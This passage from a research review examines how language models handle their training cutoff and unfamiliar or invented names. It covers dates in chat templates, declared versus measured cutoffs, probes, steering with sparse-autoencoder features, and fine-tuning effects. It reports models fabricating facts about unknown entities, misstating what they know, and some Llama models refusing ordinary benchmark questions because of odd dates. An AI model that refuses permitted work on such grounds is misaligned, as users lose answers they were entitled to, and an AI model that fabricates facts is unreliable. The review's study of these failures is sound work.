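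Larger models did better, though not reliably. With the date in the prompt, Qwen3.5 27B and 9B both always stated the right year, but the 27B model's tenses matched in 53.3% of cases and the 9B model's in 1.1%. Two models did better on tense than on the direct question. Gemma 3 4B scored 39.9% on tense against 23.1% on the question, and Qwen3.5 2B scored 36.2% against 34.5%.

The experiment shows that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is poor evidence that the date has affected anything else in the model's output. It does not establish that models ignore the date when they judge a name. Choosing "was" after "In 2025 there" is a habit learned from a huge number of sentences, but a model that reasons before answering can compare two dates explicitly.

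A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of names because it used 29 prompts that name an event without its year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The four OLMo 2 models favoured the past tense throughout, even for events after the cutoff. The tense test therefore seems to depend on a four-digit year in the prompt, and a question about a new minister often contains no year.

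### Dates in the hidden prompt

Many developers already supply a date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines chat templates, the code that turns a conversation into the text a model receives. Templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, and often a training cutoff, into hidden text before the user's first message. Llama 3.2's template gives the cutoff as December 2023 on the line directly above the date.

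A model that states its cutoff correctly may just be copying it from its prompt. Chat templates also differ in how they supply dates. The template for Llama 3.1 does not read the computer's clock, and those for IBM's Granite and Mistral's model omit the date when developers write their own system prompt.

Small models can fail to compare their training cutoff with the current date sensibly, even when given both. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that most changed the output of six open models on benchmark questions whose answers don't depend on the date. For the two Llama models, some of these dates greatly lowered accuracy, mostly because the models refused to answer. One refusal gave as its reason that the cutoff was December 2023 and the current year was 3846.

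The refusals depended on the exact wording of the date as well as on its relation to the stated cutoff. Most of the dates that lowered scores, such as ones in 1941 and 1963, came before the cutoff, which is impossible for a real date of use. When the researchers changed the stated cutoff for Llama 3.2 3B to before those years, most of the loss disappeared. But changing it to the year 3000, which puts the dates even further before the cutoff, also removed 40% to 61% of the loss. The researchers also tried 14 July of every year from 1 to 9999 on Llama 3.1 8B. No year lowered its score by more than 5.2 percentage points on two benchmarks where particular dates had lowered it by 28.1 and 36.5.

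Ordinary dates also affect answers. When one randomly chosen date from 2024 to 2026 was replaced with another, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, although average accuracy barely changed. A test of whether the date affects how a model handles new names would need to use many dates, since some answers will change for no meaningful reason.

### Declared, stated and measured cutoffs

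Three dates for a model's cutoff can be compared: the one the developer declares, the one the model gives when asked, and the one at which its knowledge measurably drops. Pęzik and colleagues collected all three for many of the models in their news quiz. Several models had more than one drop, so the table gives the last one for each.

| Model | Declared by the developer | Stated by the model | Last measured drop |
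|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
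| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

When models misstate their training cutoff, they usually give a date that is too early. Of the 34 models with a measured drop, about half stated a cutoff more than six months before the drop. Only two stated one more than six months after it, and both are small, with about 8 billion parameters.

A model that has only its training data to go on would probably guess too early a cutoff, because the data contain little about the last months before it. Hardly any of the text can be about the model itself, which did not exist yet. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked pretrained OLMo 2 models for the latest holder of various titles, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. The models named the right one for 4% of the prompts and a real but older one for 81%.

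Some models may also have learned another model's cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 all gave September 2021 as their cutoff, the date OpenAI declared for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Many ChatGPT replies on the web mention this date, so the models probably copied it from them, though nobody has traced this in the training data. The Llama models' answers match their developer's date exactly, perhaps because the template supplies it.

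The declared cutoff can also be misleading in the other direction, because a model may retain little from the final months of its training data. On Pęzik and colleagues' online leaderboard, which covers newer models, GPT-5 averaged 1.86 out of 2 on events from May 2024, 0.91 on events from July and 0.51 on events from September, the month of its declared cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 has a declared cutoff of August 2025, but its average fell from 1.50 for December 2024 to 0.62 for February 2025 and zero for June. Gemini 3 Pro's average dropped much more steeply, in December 2024, a month before its declared cutoff.

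### Answering past the stated cutoff

A stated cutoff is less useful when a model doesn't act on it. Pęzik and colleagues write that a model may state too early a cutoff and still make up events from long after its real one, and their figures for GPT-OSS-120B fit this. The model stated a cutoff of September 2021. It declined only 5.9% of the questions about the period before its measured drop, although most of that period came after the stated cutoff. It also attempted most of the questions about events after the drop, and those attempts averaged less than 0.3 out of 2, even assuming that every refusal scored zero.

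Smaller models may be less likely to decline questions about events after their scores drop. Gemma 3 4B stated a cutoff of November 2023, and its scores dropped in January 2024, but it declined only 12.6% of the questions about later events. The 27B version declined 46.1% after its own drop. Both models scored very low on those events.

The mismatch can also be harmless. Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff was April 2024, but it averaged 1.21 on events from November 2024, about as well as on events from 2021. It evidently did not withhold everything after its stated cutoff, so a model that states an early cutoff may still answer users' questions about later events.

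More recent models sometimes use dates as a reason to abstain. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often on questions that seemed harder to answer correctly. When models refused, they often cited the year of the event, but not always, which suggests that they follow no fixed rule about dates. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never refused. None of the models refused when asked to verify a statement instead of producing an answer. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained less when judging claims and references than when answering open questions.

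### Claims to know dated figures

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models know with what they claim to know, fact by fact. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly statistics such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The aim was to learn whether investors who test a model's forecasts on past data can trust its claims about which outcomes it already knows, since a model that knows an outcome isn't forecasting it.

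Each fact appears in several questions. For example, a value question asks what US inflation was in June 2023 and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. A separate question lists each value twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model does not know and is guessing. The model picks one option, so it chooses a value and a claim together.

Last month's figure is often a good guess at this month's. The researchers therefore measured knowledge only on facts where that guess is wrong, plus the interest-rate decisions, where they weighted rises, cuts and unchanged rates equally. Pure guessing has an accuracy of about 27% on the resulting 1,340 controlled facts.

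They also dated the end of each model's knowledge and the end of its claims to have that knowledge. Knowledge ends in the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between guessing and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. Claims end in the last quarter in which the model claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
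|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly, but Qian and colleagues' results imply that it claimed to know only about 45% of them. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38%.

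GPT-5 was good at locating its cutoff, disclaiming knowledge of essentially all 231 controlled facts from after it. However, it also disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the controlled facts from before the cutoff, and it got three quarters of those right. For instance, it disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then picked the correct value, 55.51.

Some of this gap may be reasonable, because recognising a price among four options is easier than recalling it, and a model could strongly favour 55.51 without being sure enough to claim knowledge. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose the right answer 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. For interest-rate decisions, all four models' claims were much closer to their accuracy.

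Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later, possibly because its claims follow the general coverage of its training data. Its scores in the news quiz first dropped in February 2023, about when its claims to know financial figures ended. It may have been trained on plenty of text about 2022 without learning the exact figures for that year. Two small Qwen models overclaimed even more, claiming knowledge of about 70% of the facts when their accuracy was 36% to 37%.

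The size of such gaps depends partly on the definition. With a looser threshold, the gap for Llama 3.3 70B stayed at six to seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

The researchers also told models to assume an earlier date and answer as they would have then. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B changed in the same way, but DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often. A date in the prompt can thus change what a model claims to know with little effect on its accuracy, much as it changed OLMo 2's stated year but not its verb tenses.

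FinDendro tests dated figures rather than entities. Its companies and statistics are all real and mostly famous, and every question gives the month, so a model can reply "I don't know" because that month is later than its cutoff. A question about an unfamiliar minister may not include a date to compare with the cutoff, so GPT-5's accuracy in judging where its training data end may not help it there.

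### From a wrong date to a wrong verdict

These studies measured the dates, but most of the consequences for names are inferred. A model's declared cutoff is often later than the point at which its knowledge drops, by ten months for GPT-OSS-120B. A model that relied on the declared date might treat people who became known in those ten months as invented, because their names would be unfamiliar despite predating the cutoff. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

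One case suggests that a model may place its cutoff too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes asking GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model falsely replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting that year. With a system prompt that put its cutoff in November 2023, a month later than the declared one, it correctly answered 15 November in San Francisco. GPT-4o may have learned of the meeting in training and denied it because of the date. But the paper acknowledges that it could also have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible visit in October.

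Kim and colleagues came closest to an experiment on names when they added a cutoff reminder to their citation test, but the reminder stated neither the cutoff nor the current date. A direct test would state both dates in the prompt, vary them independently, and ask about the same new and invented names each time. If a model uses the dates, moving the stated cutoff from before a minister's appointment to after it should make the model more likely to deny that she exists.

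## Signals of familiarity inside the model and their effect on answers

In open models, researchers can examine the computation between a question and its answer. That computation differs clearly between familiar and unfamiliar names, even in models that describe both with equal confidence.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per token in each layer. When it processes "Where was Veldrakis born?", the activations at the end of the name and at later tokens hold whatever it has computed about Veldrakis so far.

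The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. Researchers take names with known labels, such as "famous" and "invented", and fit one weight to each activation value. The weighted sum is the name's score, and the AUROC on names left out of the fitting measures how well the scores separate the two groups. A high AUROC shows that the activations differ between the groups, but not what the difference is or whether the model uses it when answering. The probe could be picking up that famous names refer to real entities, appear often in the training data or tend to have common spellings.

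A familiarity signal is a pattern in the activations that differs between names a model has often seen and names it has not. A signal of existence would have to separate real names from invented ones when both are equally unfamiliar. A study that uses only famous and invented names cannot distinguish the two signals.

Srinivas and colleagues trained probes on the Pythia models to separate real names from synthetic ones. In models with more than two billion parameters, the probes did this with an AUROC above 0.90, and they worked best just before the middle layer. They did worst on people's birthplaces and places of death, the category in which synthetic names appeared most often in the training text, which suggests that the probes were detecting familiarity.

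### Famous, obscure and invented athletes

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studies four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it uses 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. Brzezinka asked the models questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." and recorded their activations at the last token of the question, before they began to answer.

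Besides trained probes, Brzezinka used a measure that needs no labelled examples. Each layer contains thousands of artificial neurons. If a_i is the output of neuron i, its share of the layer's total activity is

p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j²

Two formulas then describe how evenly the neurons share that activity:

IPR = Σ_i p_i²

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Brzezinka hypothesized that recalling a fact concentrates activity in a few neurons, while making something up spreads it out. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons dominate, and the entropy S is high when activity is spread out. The effective number of active neurons is 1/IPR. If four neurons each have an output of 1, each has a 0.25 share of the total squared output, so the IPR is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one output rises to 3, that neuron's share becomes 0.75, the IPR rises to 0.58 and the effective number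 falls to 1.7.

The table gives the AUROC for athletes, using whichever of the two measures and whichever layer worked best.

| Model | Famous or invented? | Famous or obscure? | Obscure or invented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |
| Trained probe, all four models | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82–0.91 |

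Obscure athletes are real, but on this measure they resemble invented athletes rather than famous ones, so the measure doesn't track existence. The middle column is also the best evidence that the signal isn't just a reaction to odd spelling, since every name in that comparison belongs to a real person.

The figures in the last column are inflated, because picking the best layer and measure raises the result even when there is nothing to find. Brzezinka also counts a score that ranks the groups in reverse as a success. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes 10,000 times and repeated the whole search each time. The best AUROC reached about 0.70 to 0.72 in one shuffle out of twenty. The comparison of obscure and invented athletes has the same number of names, so its threshold should be similar. By that standard, the smallest model's 0.699 is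 no better than chance, and the next model's 0.741 is only slightly better.

The trained probes find a real difference between obscure and invented athletes, since their threshold is only about 0.72 to 0.74. But part of that difference may come from the spelling of the names. For the two larger models, the number of tokens in a name alone separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.64. Some obscure athletes may also have left a faint trace in the training data. Neither explanation requires the model to hold information about whether an athlete exists, and an ideal reasoner would have only these two clues.

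A few neurons have very large outputs whatever the input, which weakens the measure, so Brzezinka capped the top 1% of values. With three other settings, tried on the smallest model, the best AUROC for entropy fell from 0.94 to between 0.89 and 0.91, and the best layer changed. The signal was still present with these settings, but anyone using it in a product would have to tune it for each model.

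### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

The signal was nearly perfect even in the smallest model, which knew very little about the athletes. Brzezinka had each model answer every question five times and counted an athlete as known only if a strict judge accepted all five answers. The 1.5B model knew none of the 42 famous athletes and the 11B model knew 19; with a more lenient judge, the counts were 6 and 33. Small models often named the right sport and then added a medal the athlete had never won. Among the famous athletes, neither the dispersion measure nor the probes reliably separated correct answers from false ones.

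The Bielik models almost never acted on the signal. Another model classified their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes and found only two refusals and one hedge. Both refusals came from the 11B model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstention, but it doesn't fully explain the result. Under the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. Its refusals also followed familiarity rather than whether the athlete existed, since it refused slightly more often for real but obscure athletes than for invented ones.

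Brzezinka also measured how much each model's five answers about an athlete disagreed in meaning. In all four Bielik models, the answers about invented athletes disagreed less than those about obscure real athletes. In the 11B model, the average score was 0.97 for invented athletes and 1.29 for obscure real ones, where 0 means that all five answers agree. Some invented names resemble famous ones ("Roman Lewandowicz" is Brzezinka's example), which may lead a model to the same wrong guess each time. A checker that treats agreement as a sign of knowledge would therefore rate answers about invented athletes as slightly more reliable than answers about obscure real ones.

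Srinivas and colleagues looked for a more modest kind of caution, in which a model that doesn't know where someone was born writes something vague but true, such as "in his hometown". The larger Pythia models assigned higher probability to specific wrong places than to such phrases, even for synthetic people. Only the smaller models assigned higher probability to the vague phrases, perhaps because they had learned fewer place names. Here too, the activations distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the completions were no more cautious for the unfamiliar names.

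### A real mountain and an invented one

Next-token probabilities can completely obscure the difference between real and invented entities. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, sentences about mountains that stopped just before the height. The prompts described both the real Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps.

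| Mountain | Entropy of the next token | Height given |
|---|---|---|
| Everest | 1.23 | 29,032 feet |
| Cook | 2.14 | 3,724 metres |
| Silverhorn | 2.36 | about 2,800 metres |

Entropy here is calculated by applying the formula for S to the next-token probabilities, so a higher value means more uncertainty. Phi-2 was almost as certain about Silverhorn as about Cook, although it gave the right height for Cook and made one up for Silverhorn. The description probably helped, because anyone told that a mountain is the highest in a range can make a reasonable guess at its height.

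Tuomi subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and used the model's output layer to translate the difference into words. The results for Cook included "climbers", "Peaks" and "volcano", while those for Silverhorn were round numbers such as 1100 and 1200. Phi-2 evidently had associations with Cook, though not necessarily accurate ones, since Mount Cook is not a volcano. For Silverhorn, it had only a typical range of heights.

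The evidence comes from one model, and Tuomi writes that the published examples are the most illustrative of several hundred readings. The comparison also doesn't include an obscure real mountain. If a minor Andean peak were missing from Phi-2's training data, the model's activations for it might well contain only round numbers too.

The next-token probabilities did separate other pairs of real and fictional entities. Their entropy was 1.5 to 2.5 for real inventors and 3.4 to 6.3 for fictional ones. A prompt about what someone invented has far more possible continuations than one about a mountain's height.

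### When a familiar name is not real

Well-known fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes are another case in which an entity can be familiar without existing. To find entities that Llama 3.3 70B classifies correctly, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured the probability that the model would answer "REAL" for 156 real, fictional and made-up entities. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model classified 151 correctly. Four of the five errors were made-up entities that it classified as real.

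The model can therefore do more than report whether a name is familiar, since it can draw on what it has read about Holmes. It has read nothing about the made-up entities, so it probably got those right by tending to answer "not real" when a name is unfamiliar. That tendency would lead it to wrongly call a new minister "not real", but the test included no new entities. The tendency also depends on the question, as the same model often accepted invented names in *HalluLens*.

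In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, researchers asked 21 models whether a real statement was true after showing them 100 statements about either familiar fiction or unfamiliar, invented things. After the statements about invented things, the models often stopped endorsing more than half of the true statements they had previously endorsed. The statements about familiar fiction generally had a smaller effect.

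### Changing the signal to see what it does

To test whether a familiarity signal affects answers, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answers change. They first need to isolate it, which is hard because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations, and many features respond to something people can describe, such as positive sentiment.

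Researchers can then steer the model by adding a feature to its activations while it runs:

x_new = x + α·d

Here x is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. If the answer changes as expected, and pushing random features with the same strength does not change it, the feature can influence the answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used these methods to find features for known and unknown names. They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models about each one. They labelled an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and discarded the cases in between. The "unknown" entities are therefore real, so a feature that responds to them cannot be detecting that an entity doesn't exist.

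For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, separately for players, films, cities and songs. They ranked features by the smallest of these four differences, so that a feature specific to basketball would not rank highly. They chose the known-entity feature in the same way. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan", while the unknown-entity feature responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the invented player "Wilson Brown" and a nonexistent Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity feature therefore responds to obscure and invented names alike, which agrees with the results from Bielik.

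The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity feature made it refuse almost every time, and adding the known-entity feature made it refuse slightly less often. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature, refusals fell sharply. This last result is the strongest evidence that the model normally uses the signal, because steering only shows the effect of adding the signal artificially.

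The push was very large, about twice the typical size of the activations. When asked about Leo Barnhorst, a real basketball player it has no knowledge of, Gemma 2 2B answered without steering that he was born in Berlin. At steering strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such personal details. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths the output began to break down.

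### From recognition to recall

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism through the model's attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads, including some in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, copy facts from that token to the end of the question, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, those facts include "NBA" and "Clippers". These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to famous names, so the feature interferes with recall as well as prompting refusals.

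Steering had less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", Gemma 2 2B tended towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, but only a little when the researchers added the known-entity feature to unknown names. A model can thus have a usable familiarity signal and still answer incorrectly when asked whether it knows someone.

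Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features just detect improbable tokens, which are common in strange names. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the features' activity and how well the model had predicted the token. In Gemma 2, the features were active on less than 1% of tokens, far fewer than one would expect of a general detector of surprising text.

Steering had less effect on refusals in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all. In Gemma 2 9B, the best unknown-entity feature lowered attention to names significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-best did so in nine. Brzezinka later found that the spread of attention in Bielik also differs between famous and invented names. The difference appears in many heads, but only one or two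 of them rank among the best 20 in all four categories. This fits the idea that unfamiliar names disturb recall, but it doesn't show where the disturbance starts.

### A default inability to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how the model's features influence one another between a question and its answer, and found that features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this default, so the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the default stays active and the model declines.

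The researchers tested this with Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude normally declined to name Batkin's sport. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it said he played chess.

The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model could not recall any paper he had written. This explanation covers only particular examples, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public.

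If other models work similarly, the riskiest absent entities may be those whose names still appear in the training data. If the new minister was once a mayor, for example, her name could suppress the model's default of abstaining, and the model might then invent a career for her in government. The same error could occur with the fictional professor Eleanor Vance, who shares her name with a novel's heroine. An entirely unfamiliar name should be safer, and the model would by default abstain rather than falsely deny that the entity exists.

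Not every model has an effective default of this kind. The Bielik models identify names as unfamiliar almost perfectly but still describe them. Claude's default presumably comes from its training as an assistant, since training only to continue text does little to teach a model to decline.

### Perfect detection, weak control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the detection of invented things into refusals. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model on which Ferrando and colleagues got their clearest results, and asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

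The researchers then steered the model with several versions of the signal. One was the difference between the average activations for invented and real names. This difference separated the two sets of names perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. Another was a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change the refusals.

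A third direction worked better. Galeone and colleagues built it from the model's output vocabulary by subtracting the directions that promote confident first words, such as "The" and "Paris", from those that promote cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things. They call it a detection direction because it also separates invented names from real ones, but because of how they built it, it is at least as much a direction for cautious wording.

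Galeone and colleagues compared the direction for invented names with a refusal direction, built in the same way from words such as "No" and "cannot". They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.12 for the vocabulary directions and −0.06 for the direction based on average activations. They conclude that detecting an invented name and refusing to answer are largely separate computations. In three other models, the cosine for the vocabulary directions was also between 0.12 and 0.20.

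That consistency is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers used the same word lists for every model and the lists for the two directions share words. "I" is promoted in both directions and "The" is subtracted in both, which raises the cosine, although "It" is on opposite sides, which lowers it. The cosine also doesn't predict behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest of the four values, at 0.20, and refused every question about an invented thing, while Gemma 2 2B usually made up an answer. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the angle cannot show how easy a model is to steer.

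Mixing the two vocabulary directions worked best. The researchers turned the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model started wrongly refusing only one of 55 questions about real things. But in a preliminary test with 20 invented names, the detection direction alone raised refusals from 12 to 17, and the mixture raised them to 18. With so few names, a difference of one refusal doesn't show that the turn helped.

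### Why the two steering studies disagree

Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question by adding a signal of unfamiliarity. Galeone and colleagues used signals that detect invented names perfectly, but got little effect or the opposite one. They do not discuss the earlier study, so an explanation for the different results has to come from comparing the designs.

| | Ferrando and colleagues | Galeone and colleagues |
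|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B, chat version | Gemma 2 2B, chat version |
| Unfamiliar names | Real entities the model knew nothing about | Invented entities, many with fantasy-like names |
| Signal | One feature, chosen to work for players, films, cities and songs | Difference of averages, a late feature, or directions from output words |
| Place of the push | The feature's layer, at the end of the name and of the user's message | Layers 20 to 25 for the vocabulary directions; the late feature is in layer 22 |
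| Effect | Nearly 100% refusals | Fewer refusals, no change, or fabrication down from 70% to 40% |

Both studies used the same model, so the choice of model cannot explain their disagreement. Both also found that the larger Gemma 2 9B is harder to steer.

The choice of names probably contributes. "Norlandia" and "Karvistan" look invented, and Galeone and colleagues could sort 83% of the names correctly using only the size of the numbers that represent them at the input, before the first layer. A direction fitted to such names may mostly capture their spelling or the form of the questions, and the researchers suspect the form of the questions. There is no reason to expect that adding more of either signal to the activations would make the model refuse. Ferrando and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they used only real names and required their feature to work for four types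 of entity.

The names can't be the whole explanation either. Galeone and colleagues also tested a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to unfamiliar names, similar to the one that worked so well in the other study, but theirs came from layer 22. Most of the recall that Ferrando and colleagues describe happens earlier, with important attention heads in layers 18 and 20, so steering in layer 22 comes too late to affect those heads. The vocabulary directions have the same timing problem.

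A result from Galeone and colleagues does not fit this account. When they switched off all attention from layer 17 onwards, the model still answered 95% of the questions about real things correctly, and its refusals of questions about invented things rose from 60% to 75%. If the heads in layers 18 and 20 were essential for recall, the model should have answered far fewer questions correctly. Earlier heads may be enough for very easy questions, such as the capital of France, but in that case the effect on attention may matter less for refusals than Ferrando and colleagues suggest.

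The amount added to the activations may also matter. Ferrando and colleagues added about twice the activations' typical size. Galeone and colleagues added about a fifth of the typical size in each of six layers, so their total may not be much smaller. The papers also give quite different figures for the typical size, so an exact comparison is impossible.

The method therefore seems the most likely cause, especially the researchers' choice of feature and layer. The artificial names may also have contributed. This is an inference from two papers that differ in many ways at once. Researchers could test it by adding the earlier study's feature, at the layer and strength used in that study, while the model answers the questions about Norlandia. If the model then refuses, "failed control" would describe the signals that Galeone and colleagues chose rather than a general gap between detection and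 action.

### Songs released after the cutoff

The only clear work on newly emerged entities in this research is a small check in the appendix to the paper by Ferrando and colleagues. They collected the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' cutoff, and counted how often their two features were active.

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
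|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The signal is mostly correct, since the unknown-entity feature was active much more often than the known-entity one. But in the Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature was inactive for nearly half of the new songs. Song titles often reuse common phrases or the titles of older songs, so a new song can have a familiar name. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this possible overlap with the training data.

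The check included no invented songs, so it doesn't show whether the features respond differently to new and invented titles. No published study appears to have made that comparison inside a model. The argument from Bayes' rule suggests there would be little difference. The Bielik results also suggest this, since obscure and invented athletes were hard to tell apart, but obscure athletes may have left traces in the training data that a new song cannot.

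If researchers asked a language model to invent 283 song titles, a probe that separated them from real new titles might only have learned what titles invented by language models look like.

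## How training changes the response to unfamiliar names

A model's activations usually differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, but some models describe the unfamiliar ones anyway while others decline to answer. Fine-tuning can change this response, and a few hundred examples can be enough to make a model that used to decline start inventing answers.

### The answer a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a fine-tuned model falls back on a standard response when it can't answer, and that the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data determine that response. If an example asks about something the model already knows, training can build on an existing link between question and answer. If the subject is unfamiliar, there is little to build on, and the model can reduce its training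 error more easily by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess":

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the answer or reward attached to example i, and L is the training loss. The blind guess does not depend on the question.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of the trivia dataset TriviaQA. They counted a question as less familiar the more often the model got it wrong before fine-tuning. In the first version, every question had its true answer, and the fine-tuned model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. In the second, the unfamiliar questions had the answer "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often, instead of a wrong answer, as test questions became less familiar. The third had the same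 number of "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and the model gave that reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. Which questions had that answer in training therefore mattered more than how many did.

A multiple-choice test gave an even clearer result. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's predictions for other unfamiliar questions approached the same split.

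Rewards had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

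All these questions were about real things, so "I don't know" was an accurate label. The label "There is no such person" was not used in these experiments. If the blind-guess account is right, training a model to give that reply to unfamiliar examples would make it say the same about unfamiliar people in general, which would be correct for the chemist Veldrakis but wrong for the minister.

### New facts and forgotten ones

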